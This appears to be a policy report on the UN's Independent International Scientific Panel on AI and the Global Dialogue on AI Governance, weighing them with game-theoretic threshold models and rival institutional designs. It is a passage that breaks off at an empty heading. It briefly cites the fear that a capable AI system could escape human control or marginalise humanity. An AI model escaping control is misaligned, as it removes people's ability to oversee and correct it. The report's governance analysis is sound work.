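# Expert panels and recurring intergovernmental talks as the minimum basis for international coordination on AI

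## What an expert panel and a recurring dialogue are, and what they may do

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments adjust what they do about AI in light of what other governments do. They may pool evidence, agree on technical standards, or promise one another to keep certain systems off the market. Since August 2025 the United Nations (UN) has had two bodies for this purpose, neither of which can impose obligations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Scientific Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

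Many governments and scholars regard an expert panel and recurring talks as the minimum that international coordination on AI needs. Others think the two are far too weak for the risks. Judging between these views requires defining some terms and stating exactly what powers governments gave the two bodies.

### The parts of coordination

Coordination involves six kinds of work. Governments need a shared account of what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, and a regular place to meet and negotiate. They may write common standards, such as a procedure for testing a model before release, and make commitments about their own conduct. Verification means checking by agreed means whether parties keep their commitments, and enforcement means penalizing those that don't.

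*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the list differently, into eight functions. Four concern science and technology: safety research, consensus on opportunities and risks, development of advanced AI, and wider access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

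The United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group, ranked seven functions by "institutional hardness" in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), from horizon-scanning and scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. The earlier *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) gave rough estimates of 6 to 12 months to set up scientific assessment or regular meetings, and 36 months for enforcement or for monitoring and verification. These are planning estimates that assume governments want such institutions. People who commented on the interim report said that states would have to take on treaty obligations before anyone could set up monitoring or enforcement, and that nobody had yet made the case for doing so with AI.

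### From a single meeting to an inspectorate

Institutions that do this work range from very light to very heavy. The table sets out six forms and what each can contribute.

| Form | Example | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off meeting | UK AI Safety Summit, 2023 | Draw attention to a problem and produce a declaration | Any follow-up of its own |
| Expert panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Supply shared facts | Power to make anyone act on them |
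| Recurring dialogue with a secretariat | Global Dialogue | Keep governments in contact and, if they wish, let them negotiate | Power to bind participants |
| Standards or peer-review body | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Write common standards and check national rules against them | Legal penalties of its own |
| Treaty with a conference of parties | Paris Agreement on climate | Hold binding commitments and collect reports on them | Inspectors, unless the treaty provides them |
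| Agency with inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Verify on site | Power to punish |

In this report, an expert panel is a standing group of specialists that produces assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research written for decision-makers. Ho and colleagues report that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one IPCC assessment, drawing on some 14,000 papers. A recurring dialogue differs from a series of separate conferences in having a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares meetings, documents and reports.

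The arrangements further down the table differ mainly in how closely outsiders may examine what states do. Under the Paris Agreement, states report on themselves. FATF, which sets rules against money laundering, examines whether countries have adopted good regulations, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does something similar for air safety. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues point out that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it.

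Writers on AI who want an institution with force most often cite the IAEA as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that states make their commitments in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency checks that they keep them. The agency has 178 member states and a board of 35. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), its inspectors report to the board, which can take a matter to the UN Security Council if it believes that a state is breaking its obligations. The agency has no authority beyond that referral. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that enforcement remains difficult in times of geopolitical tension, even where inspectors do their work.

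Conversely, light bodies can have more influence than their legal powers suggest. Many states outside FATF follow its standards because they see an advantage in it. States also keep flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification out of their airspace. In both cases the pressure comes from parties with their own reasons to use the body's standards or findings. Real institutions also span more than one row of the table. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that most analyses stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology, and that several proposals combine functions of the IAEA, the IPCC, ICAO and the physics laboratory CERN.

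### A minimum for what?

"Minimum" here means the smallest set of bodies that a given function cannot do without. The answer therefore changes with the function.

An expert panel is enough to establish shared facts, and a permanent, official one may be more than is needed. Ho and colleagues thought that the speed of AI progress might call for nimbler panels with less political authority. Governments need to meet more than once to learn what others would accept; a panel helps but isn't essential. Common standards require people to draft and revise technical text between meetings. Verification requires a promise precise enough to check and someone with the right to check it, and panels and dialogues provide neither.

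Two people can thus disagree about whether the UN pair is sufficient and both be right about the function they have in mind. A further claim is that governments will not reach the harder functions unless they first have the softer ones. The Advisory Body leaned this way in its final report, arguing that a working system of rules needs a shared understanding of the science and common ground behind the standards. This claim about how cooperation develops can be tested against the history of other treaties.

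### The UN Scientific Panel on paper

The UN General Assembly established both bodies in a single four-page text, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). According to its record, the Assembly, in which each of the 193 UN member states has one vote, adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025, after months of negotiation. The preamble restricts both bodies to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI.

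Paragraph 1 sets up a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General publishes an open call and recommends 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. The list must balance expertise, disciplines, regions, gender and levels of technological development, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The Assembly appointed the first 40 members in February 2026.

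Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it named nobody to rule on them. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) shows that practice elsewhere varies widely. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The resolution would permit either arrangement, or a weaker one.

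The Panel's main product is an annual summary report, and it also writes thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its members synthesise and analyse existing research. They have no mandate to run their own experiments on AI models and no right to demand data from the companies that build them, which matters because those companies hold much of the evidence.

The report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula close to the IPCC's. Non-prescriptive means describing evidence and the likely effects of options without recommending a policy. For example, if the question is whether outside experts should test powerful models before release, the Panel may report what such tests have caught, what they miss and what they cost, but it may not say that governments should require them.

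The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The members may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to give an update and hear governments' views.

The resolution contains no rules of procedure. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, treats this as a major departure from earlier panels. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that directs the body, sets its rules and approves its reports. In government approval, governments agree on the wording of a report's summary before publication, which gives them a stake in the result and also a chance to weaken it.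 The UN Scientific Panel has no plenary, and its own officers must work out the rules.

Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter what the Panel publishes. On paper, the resolution gives them no step at which to do so, and the United Nations says in its published answers about the Panel that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This arrangement saves time. Oweke counts six to seven years for an IPCC cycle and three for an IPBES cycle, against one for the Panel. The drawback may be political. A government will find it awkward to disown a summary it has approved line by line, but no government has endorsed the Panel's reports.

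### The Global Dialogue on paper

Paragraph 4 creates the Global Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and exchanging experience. It lists seven themes: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; gaps in national capacity; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI; compatibility between countries' approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The stated aim is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to narrow digital divides. Safety is only one of the seven themes, and the mandate as a whole leans towards development.

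The meeting lasts at most two days a year, alongside an existing UN event, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The first session ran on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, and the second is due on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Each session must include a plenary open to governments and other participants, a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

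For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary, which no government has to approve. The United Nations, in its answers about the Dialogue, says this is deliberate. It says the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", so every country can take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal bargaining.

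Paragraph 8 of the resolution, however, instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments in order to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation in which governments first promised to create both bodies. An earlier draft had called for negotiations on a declaration, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Governments would probably still need to negotiate to agree on common understandings. The resolution doesn't specify what form the understandings should take or what happens if the consultations fail.

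### Staff, money and legal force

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so the resolution brought no new money from the UN budget. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's educational and scientific agency, UNESCO. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to entrust the support to that office and wanted to draw on the wider UN system. The same three organisations and the Secretary-General's executive office form the Dialogue's joint secretariat. In paragraph 11, the Assembly also encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these are made public.

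None of this obliges a state to act. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly discuss almost any international question and make recommendations to member states. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that these recommendations do not legally bind members, and that only Security Council resolutions can.

The Assembly has authority over the UN's own affairs. It can create subsidiary bodies, and it approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay their shares. Accordingly, in resolution 79/325 it "establishes" the Panel and the Dialogue and "requests" support from the Secretary-General, but only "encourages" states and companies to contribute. No government has to attend the Dialogue, answer the Panel's findings or change a law because of them. The two bodies cannot license a model, inspect a data centre or penalise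 a developer. The Assembly could not have given them such binding authority over states or companies by resolution alone. States would have to grant it, most plausibly through a treaty.

Adoption without a vote therefore carries some political weight, since wide agreement is the Assembly's best way to get states to follow a recommendation. That weight is limited, because about 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass this way and consensus means only that no state objected strongly enough to ask for a vote.

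The future of the two bodies is also not settled. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference during the review of the Global Digital Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027. The first Panel members will then be a little over halfway through their three-year terms.

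## Theory: which obstacles to cooperation can information and talk remove?

A body that cannot oblige, pay or punish anyone can still change what governments believe about a problem and what they expect other governments to do. Whether this is enough depends on why they aren't already cooperating. Some governments fail to act because they don't understand a danger or don't trust the people describing it. Some would act if they were confident that others would too, which is a coordination problem. Others understand the danger well but gain by leaving other governments to provide a shared benefit, which economists call free-riding. Expert panels and recurring talks are clearly useful against ignorance and mutual doubt. Free-riding is harder to address, although better information can remove the incentive for it under some conditions.

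### How experts gain influence over governments

The standard account of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

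Haas argued that governments may not know what their interests are on technical questions, whereas many theories of international relations assume that states know their interests and bargain for them. It often takes a crisis to make leaders notice this uncertainty. They then turn to specialists, who can explain the likely results of each option, show how one issue affects another, help the state work out what it wants, and draft policies. If several governments take advice from specialists who share the same understanding of the problem, their policies may converge without outside pressure. The specialists' influence lasts longer when some of them obtain posts in ministries and international secretariats.

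This can happen even between military rivals. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that an American community of experts played a key role in creating the shared international understanding behind nuclear arms control. The community was made up of factions with some common ground, so experts apparently don't have to agree on everything to have an effect.

The UN Scientific Panel is not an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Its members need not share any convictions, and its non-prescriptive mandate rules out the common policy project in Haas's definition. The Panel could help such a community form, but creating a panel doesn't by itself produce the influence Haas described.

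Haas also set limits on the theory. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the outcome. Earlier research had found governments no more willing to give up autonomy on technical matters than on security, and less willing once they saw the political drawbacks. Leaders can also cite expert findings to justify waiting. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. Such studies can show how experts influence policy, but they provide little evidence of how often experts do so.

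### What makes an assessment usable

Governments ignore many competent assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, explained this by separating three judgments that users make:

- **Credibility** is whether users find the information scientifically plausible and its sources trustworthy. People who can't check the science themselves judge by who took part and which organisation was in charge.
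- **Salience** is whether the information bears on a decision that users actually face, and arrives in time for it. A farmer needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall.
- **Legitimacy** is whether users regard the process as fair and think that it took their concerns and circumstances into account.

An assessment must meet a minimum standard on all three with several audiences at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little effect because it didn't address the questions that interested the parties to the biodiversity convention, its main audience. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

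Efforts to improve one quality can damage another. Involving officials helps experts ask useful questions, but it may make the answers look political and therefore less credible. Sometimes the qualities reinforce each other, as when wider participation brings in local knowledge and also makes the process seem fairer.

The design of the UN Scientific Panel reflects these trade-offs. Its balanced membership and paired co-chairs should help its legitimacy. The lack of a government approval step should help its credibility, though it also removes a chance for officials to ask for what they need. The ban on prescribing policy protects the Panel from charges of lobbying, but a minister who wants to know what to do may find its reports less useful. Since users make these judgments separately, governments in Washington, Beijing and Nairobi may judge the same report differently.

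Cash and colleagues drew their evidence from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. In much of this work, the users wanted the information and could act on it for their own benefit. But a state that benefits from other states' restraint may do nothing even if it finds a report credible, salient and legitimate.

### Why states choose agreements that do not bind them

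Legal scholars distinguish hard law from soft law by how strictly an agreement binds its parties, how precise its wording is, and how much power it gives to a third party such as a court. Hard law sets precise, legally binding obligations and gives an outside body the power to interpret or apply them. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects.

Governments often have good reasons to prefer the softer form. They give up less sovereignty, and they can usually agree faster because a mistake does less harm. When they are unsure how a problem will develop, they can try an arrangement and revise it as they learn. Compromise is also easier between states with very different interests and capacities.

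Two other explanations for non-binding agreements concern what happens after states sign them. If governments only need an obvious solution that each expects the others to choose, a non-binding text can provide it, and legal force adds little. The second explanation is that when one state is penalized, it typically loses more than anyone else gains. Harder law therefore deters some violations but increases states' combined losses from those that still occur, so states may rationally accept a few more violations in exchange for smaller losses from each.

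The case for starting with soft arrangements on AI is fairly strong, because the technology changes quickly and governments disagree about the risks. But soft arrangements don't necessarily lead to hard ones. In *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) say that soft law can be an alternative to hard law, complement it, or work against it. For instance, a government that wants no treaty on AI could cite the Global Dialogue as proof that the subject already has a forum.

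### When knowing the danger point is enough

This explains why governments might listen to experts and prefer to talk without binding themselves, but not why a state would make a real sacrifice for the common good. The economist Scott Barrett asked whether fear of a catastrophe could replace enforcement. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), he modelled a danger that strikes all countries if their combined efforts fall short of a threshold. He found that the answer depends on how precisely countries know where the threshold lies.

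An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five similar states can each exercise restraint, measured in units such as a month's delay in training a more powerful AI model. For each unit a state supplies, it loses 10 and every state gains 1 in ordinary safety benefits. If the total falls short of the threshold, a catastrophe occurs and each state loses 50.

First, suppose every state knows that the threshold is 10 units of restraint, and each promises 2. If one state withheld a single unit, it would save 10, but the total would fall to 9 and the catastrophe would follow, so the state would lose 50 plus the ordinary benefit of 1. Since every state would lose 51 to save 10, each has reason to keep its promise even though nobody will punish it for breaking it.

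Next, suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 5 and 15 units, with equal probability. To be safe, the states must supply 15 units, or 3 each. A state that withholds one unit raises the probability of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points. Supplying that unit is worth 50/10 + 1 = 6 to the state but costs it 10, so the state withholds it. The others reason the same way, and restraint collapses. Yet under full restraint each state would have had a net cost of 15 (30 spent, 15 received), compared with a loss of 50 from the catastrophe. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

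Restraint is again the better choice when the range is narrow enough. If *R* is the width of the range, a state keeps its last unit when 50/*R* + 1 is greater than 10, so *R* must be less than 50/9, or about 5.6 units.

| What states know about the threshold | Value of one unit to the state supplying it | Cost of the unit | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact location | 51 | 10 | Keeps its promise |
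| Within 5 units | 11 | 10 | Keeps its promise |
| Within 10 units | 6 | 10 | Free-rides |
| Within 20 units | 3.5 | 10 | Free-rides |

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) gives the general rule. States can sustain restraint when the range of possible tipping points is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*), where *X* is the loss from catastrophe, *c* is the cost of a unit of restraint, and *b* is the ordinary benefit of that unit to the state that supplies it.

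In this example, narrowing the range from 20 units to 10 is a considerable scientific achievement but changes nobody's behaviour, while narrowing it from 6 to 5 changes everybody's. An expert panel could therefore do good work for years with no visible political effect, then have a large effect after one more modest improvement. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similarly abrupt change in a laboratory game.

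The type of uncertainty matters too. States that care only about average outcomes will behave the same way whether a catastrophe is certain to cause a loss of 50 or equally likely to cause a loss of 20 or 80, so reducing uncertainty about the size of the loss does not help unless it changes the average. If the expected loss rises from 50 to 100, the dividing line moves from 5.6 units to 11.1, and restraint holds even with a range of 10. A panel can therefore contribute by showing that a catastrophe would be worse than governments had assumed, as well as by locating the threshold.

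In Barrett's fuller model, much less uncertainty is enough to destroy countries' individual incentive to avoid catastrophe, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before. In one calculation, 20 countries face a threshold known to be exactly 600 units. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, and self-interest is enough to avoid it if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 421. If the threshold is instead somewhere between 590 and 610, the figure for the group rises only to 55, but the figure for self-interest rises to 8,703. How precise a panel would have to be therefore depends heavily on assumptions about costs.

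Precision can also be dangerous. In the model, states that know the threshold restrain themselves just enough to reach it, leaving no safety margin. If a panel reported a narrow range with too much confidence, governments could successfully coordinate on too little restraint.

### What talking adds

Knowing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. In the earlier case, where everyone knows that 10 units are needed, if no other state is acting, a single state would have to supply all 10 at a cost of 100. It would avoid a loss of 50 and gain 10 in ordinary benefits, so it does better to do nothing. Mutual restraint and mutual inaction are both equilibria, meaning that no state gains by changing course alone. Scientific findings cannot determine which one occurs, because that depends on what each state expects the others to do.

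Meetings can help governments move together from the bad outcome to the good one, if they announce what they will do and believe one another. The political scientist George Downs explained in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998) that coordination problems in general don't require enforcement, because no party can gain by departing from an agreed rule. His examples include rules for bank transfers between countries, for emergencies at sea and for giving notice of nuclear accidents.

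Barrett, however, relied on a treaty to bring states to the good outcome. Suppose six players hold 40 euros each and must contribute a total of 120 to avoid a probable loss of everything they have left. A treaty sets each player's contribution at 20. If one player leaves, the treaty requires the other five to contribute only 84 in total. The player who left must then either pay the missing 36 or face the likely loss, and can expect to end up with about 4 euros instead of 20, so nobody wants to leave. But this works only if the remaining five can commit to stopping at 84, and Barrett justified that assumption by the principle that treaties bind their parties.

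The Global Dialogue can't create that kind of commitment, but it can give governments a place to state their intentions, and its common understandings might show them which outcome to expect. In a pure coordination problem, that may be enough. But participants who doubt that others will follow through may still want a treaty, even though in theory nobody has an incentive to cheat.

### The enforcement objection

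By the 1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states generally comply with their agreements, with punishment playing little part, and that violations mostly result from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. They recommended assistance, better ways of settling disputes, and transparency. If they were right, the lack of binding authority in the UN's AI bodies would be a minor defect.

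Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compared treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep. Learning whether enforcement matters therefore requires looking at an agreement's depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

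In their model of a trade agreement, two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut them by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. The deepest cut they can sustain, about 37 per cent, requires the threat of permanent retaliation. More ambitious agreements require longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying.

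The history of arms control partly supports this. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of launchers but allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent. The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the argument. The START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons in Europe. Neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues answered that the political system which would otherwise have built those weapons had ceased to exist. That is less convincing for the intermediate-range treaty, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Deep cooperation without formal penalties thus seems possible. But the intermediate-range treaty included on-site inspections, which neither UN body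 can provide.

Supporters of the softer approach also argue that transparency alone deters cheating, because a state expects to gain less from cheating if it thinks others will discover it. Downs and colleagues replied that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Between the world wars, American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations of the Washington naval treaty, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

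States can enforce an agreement even if the body that hosts the talks does not. Downs counted as enforcement any threatened action that cancels the gain from cheating, including withholding a loan, excluding the cheat from another agreement or halting unrelated negotiations. Individual states could do these things over AI whatever the General Assembly decides. But when an agreement benefits everyone, its members can't easily deny that benefit to a cheat, and each member has less reason to take on the burden of punishing as membership grows. Both problems are serious for a forum open to 193 states.

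Downs also observed that young regimes often produce only statements of principle and forums for negotiation, because these give states little to defect from. The Global Dialogue fits this description. Some legal scholars expect that discussion and shared information will gradually draw members into deeper commitments, and that threats would only discourage states from joining. Downs doubted this. He argued that outside factors such as changes in relative prices matter more, and that agreements demanding large changes in behaviour tend to have stronger enforcement. Scott and Stephan counter in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that evidence from private contracts suggests outside coercion can crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping an agreement.

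The disagreement is only about whether a given problem more closely resembles a coordination problem or a prisoners' dilemma. Downs and colleagues don't claim that coordination problems need punishment, and Barrett agrees with them that prisoners' dilemmas are hard to solve without it. If governments can't locate a threshold for AI precisely enough, then in the model they face a prisoners' dilemma, and neither an assessment nor a meeting will change what each of them gains by defecting.

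### Talk and information between rivals

A state's promise is informative only if the state would not make it while planning to break it. When each government wants to show restraint as long as the others do, each has good reason to be honest about its plans. In a prisoners' dilemma, a government wants others to hold back whether or not it will do so itself, so honest and dishonest governments make the same promise and listeners learn little from it. Game theorists call statements that carry no penalty if false cheap talk. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game, players largely kept non-binding pledges when they knew the threshold and mostly broke them when the range of possible thresholds was widest.

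The harm may start before states make any pledges. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), a summary of a seminar by Barrett, describes how states that know the best collective target can still have an incentive to propose a weaker one. They may then pledge less than the weaker target requires and do less than they pledged. States could repeat this sequence at every yearly meeting and still agree on a text each time.

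More information can also make cooperation harder. Barrett's model treats the cost of restraint as fixed, but between rivals that cost includes any advantage the other side gains in the meantime. A panel might narrow the threshold range from 10 units to 5, which would normally be enough for restraint to hold. But if its report also shows AI to be more valuable, militarily or commercially, than governments had believed, giving up a unit might cost 15 instead of 10. The state would gain only 11 from giving up the unit, so it would press ahead. The range would have to fall below 50/14, or about 3.6 units, for restraint to hold.

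In this example the report is accurate and both rivals believe it, so better science would not solve the problem. A report could also have the opposite effect. Evidence that a rival is less advanced than feared, or that a system is too unreliable to give anyone an advantage, would make waiting less risky. A panel that studies both the opportunities and the risks of AI can't know beforehand which effect its findings will have.

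### What people dispute about AI

Barrett built the model for climate change, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for AI. The most basic is that a threshold exists. People who fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control imagine something like a threshold, with manageable danger below a certain level of capability and sudden, shared damage above it. Others expect harm to accumulate gradually through fraud, accidents, job losses and the concentration of power. If they are right, states have no threshold to fear crossing, and the usual incentive to free-ride on others' efforts remains.

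Even if a threshold exists, nobody may be able to find it in time. Climate scientists have evidence from the distant past, which suggests that the polar ice sheets have a critical point between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Barrett thought even this range was far too wide. Researchers have looked for early signs of a tipping point, such as a system recovering more slowly from small disturbances, but the signs can be false or absent, and they appear only when the threshold is already close. AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes. Tests of current models can reveal dangerous abilities, but inferring from them the level at which control would fail is a further step.

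States would also need a common measure of restraint. Emissions can be measured in tonnes, but a month's delay by a leading AI developer isn't equivalent to a month's delay by a company far behind it. Computing power is easier to count, but a limit on it would become outdated if developers learned to do more with the same amount. States must also be able to see whether others are showing restraint, since they can't respond to a shortfall they don't notice.

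The model also assumes that all countries are alike and that a catastrophe would hurt them equally. A government that expects to win a race, or to be safe from its consequences, will expect a smaller loss, so it will hold back only if the threshold is known much more precisely. A government that regards the possible loss as practically unlimited may want to hold back however uncertain the threshold is, provided its own restraint reduces the danger.

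The most hopeful difference may be the number of states that matter. In Barrett's model, a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among up to three countries even without the fear of catastrophe, but it achieves little among many. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are based in only a few states. If restraint by those few would be enough, the theory favours a small agreement between them. A worldwide dialogue would then mainly let other governments, which share the risk, put pressure on those few.

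## What designers proposed and what governments accepted

Between 2023 and 2025, scholars and officials drew up several plans for international bodies on AI. Nearly all included some form of expert assessment. The plans differed on how far governments should control the experts and whether states also needed an institution with power over AI developers. When governments negotiated resolution 79/325 in 2025, they argued for eight months about the experts and what the Global Dialogue should produce. The drafts published between February and July included no institution with power over AI developers or anyone else.

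### Light institutions first

In its 2024 report, the UN's High-level Advisory Body argued for starting with limited institutions. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would have had authority over states. The panel would publish an annual report, quarterly digests and occasional reports on emerging issues, and the dialogue would meet twice a year. Governments later accepted only one annual report, with optional briefs, and one meeting a year.

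The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one at that stage. It wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. On this view, one purpose of a panel is to help governments find out whether they need anything stronger. The Advisory Body had earlier estimated that monitoring or enforcement would take about three years to set up, which is a problem if states wait for clear evidence of serious danger before they start.

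Ho and colleagues had proposed a wider range of institutions in 2023, grouping their eight functions into four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for safety research. The UN Scientific Panel resembles the commission. Even an excellent commission would not set standards or carry out safety research, because those jobs belong to the other bodies.

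Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in 2024 for two separate assessments of AI. The UN would produce periodic reports on a broad range of AI issues, with close involvement by governments, while independent scientists would continue an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments are more likely to use findings they helped commission and review, but a process that involves them this closely is too slow to keep up with AI. The UN instead created one panel that covers a broad range of issues and reports every year, with little involvement by governments.

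### A council that could overrule the experts

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine speed and political support in one body. They published the plan in April 2025, while governments were negotiating the resolution, in response to its first full draft.

Under one proposal, the UN General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms. Each region might get three or four seats, with the rest open to general election, and by custom the leading AI countries would always be members. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts from a list prepared by the UN Secretary-General's staff. Nobody with current ties to a government or an AI company could serve on the committee. The experts would lead four working groups, on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and the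 UN's development goals. Each group would have 15 to 20 specialists, up to three of whom could have ties to industry.

The working groups would publish reports and updates every six months, and the expert committee would combine them into an annual report in time for the Global Dialogue. Any state on the council could then add a footnote recording its dissent, much as states enter reservations to parts of a treaty, but changing the experts' wording would require the support of two-thirds of the council for each amendment. The council would approve the finished report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

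Morse and colleagues took the idea of a council from ICAO, whose 36-state council appoints its expert commission, and the IAEA, whose 35-state board approves updates to safety standards. They preferred voting to the IPCC's consensus rule because a one-year cycle leaves little time to bargain over every line.

The plan's appeal is that one government could no longer hold up a sentence it disliked, because an amendment would need 27 votes if all 40 states voted. Its main political problem is that a group of governments could still block the report or, depending on who held the seats, rewrite it. Fourteen governments could withhold approval from the whole report. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, now includes 134 of the UN's 193 members, so a proportional share of the 40 seats would be about 28. If those states voted together, they could rewrite the experts' findings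 against the wishes of everyone else on the council.

### Designs with a higher minimum

Some designers think a panel and regular talks fall well short of the minimum. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier plans for international agreements and in 2025 proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would agree on a threshold of computing power, and anyone who wanted to develop a model above it would have to accept audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

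The treaty's designers want more than a body that can only describe the danger, because some leading experts believe that advanced AI could marginalise or extinguish humanity. If those experts are right, such a body would leave the decision with whichever developer or state gains most from going ahead. The designers treat scientific consensus as one of five processes that an agreement needs, along with standards, auditing, verification and incentives to take part.

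Those who want international powers in place from the start disagree with the Advisory Body mainly about warning time. Governments can begin with a panel and add powers later if evidence of serious danger will appear years before the danger itself, but they need those powers beforehand if the evidence and the harm may arrive together. Studying institutions can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how AI develops.

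| Design | Who assesses | Role of governments | Output | Power over states or developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, 2024 | Scientific panel | Separate policy dialogue, twice a year | Annual report, quarterly digests, occasional reports | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental body | Expert consensus on opportunities and risks | None for the commission; possible monitoring by a separate organisation |
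| Pouget and colleagues, 2024 | UN process and independent scientists, separately | Close involvement in the UN report only | Periodic UN report, annual report on advanced AI | None |
| Morse and colleagues, 2025 | Committee of 15 to 20 experts with four working groups | Council of 40 states approves experts and report | Reports every six months and an annual summary | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Network of AI safety institutes | States bind themselves by treaty | Audits above a computing threshold | Can pause development |

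### The first outline and the two committees

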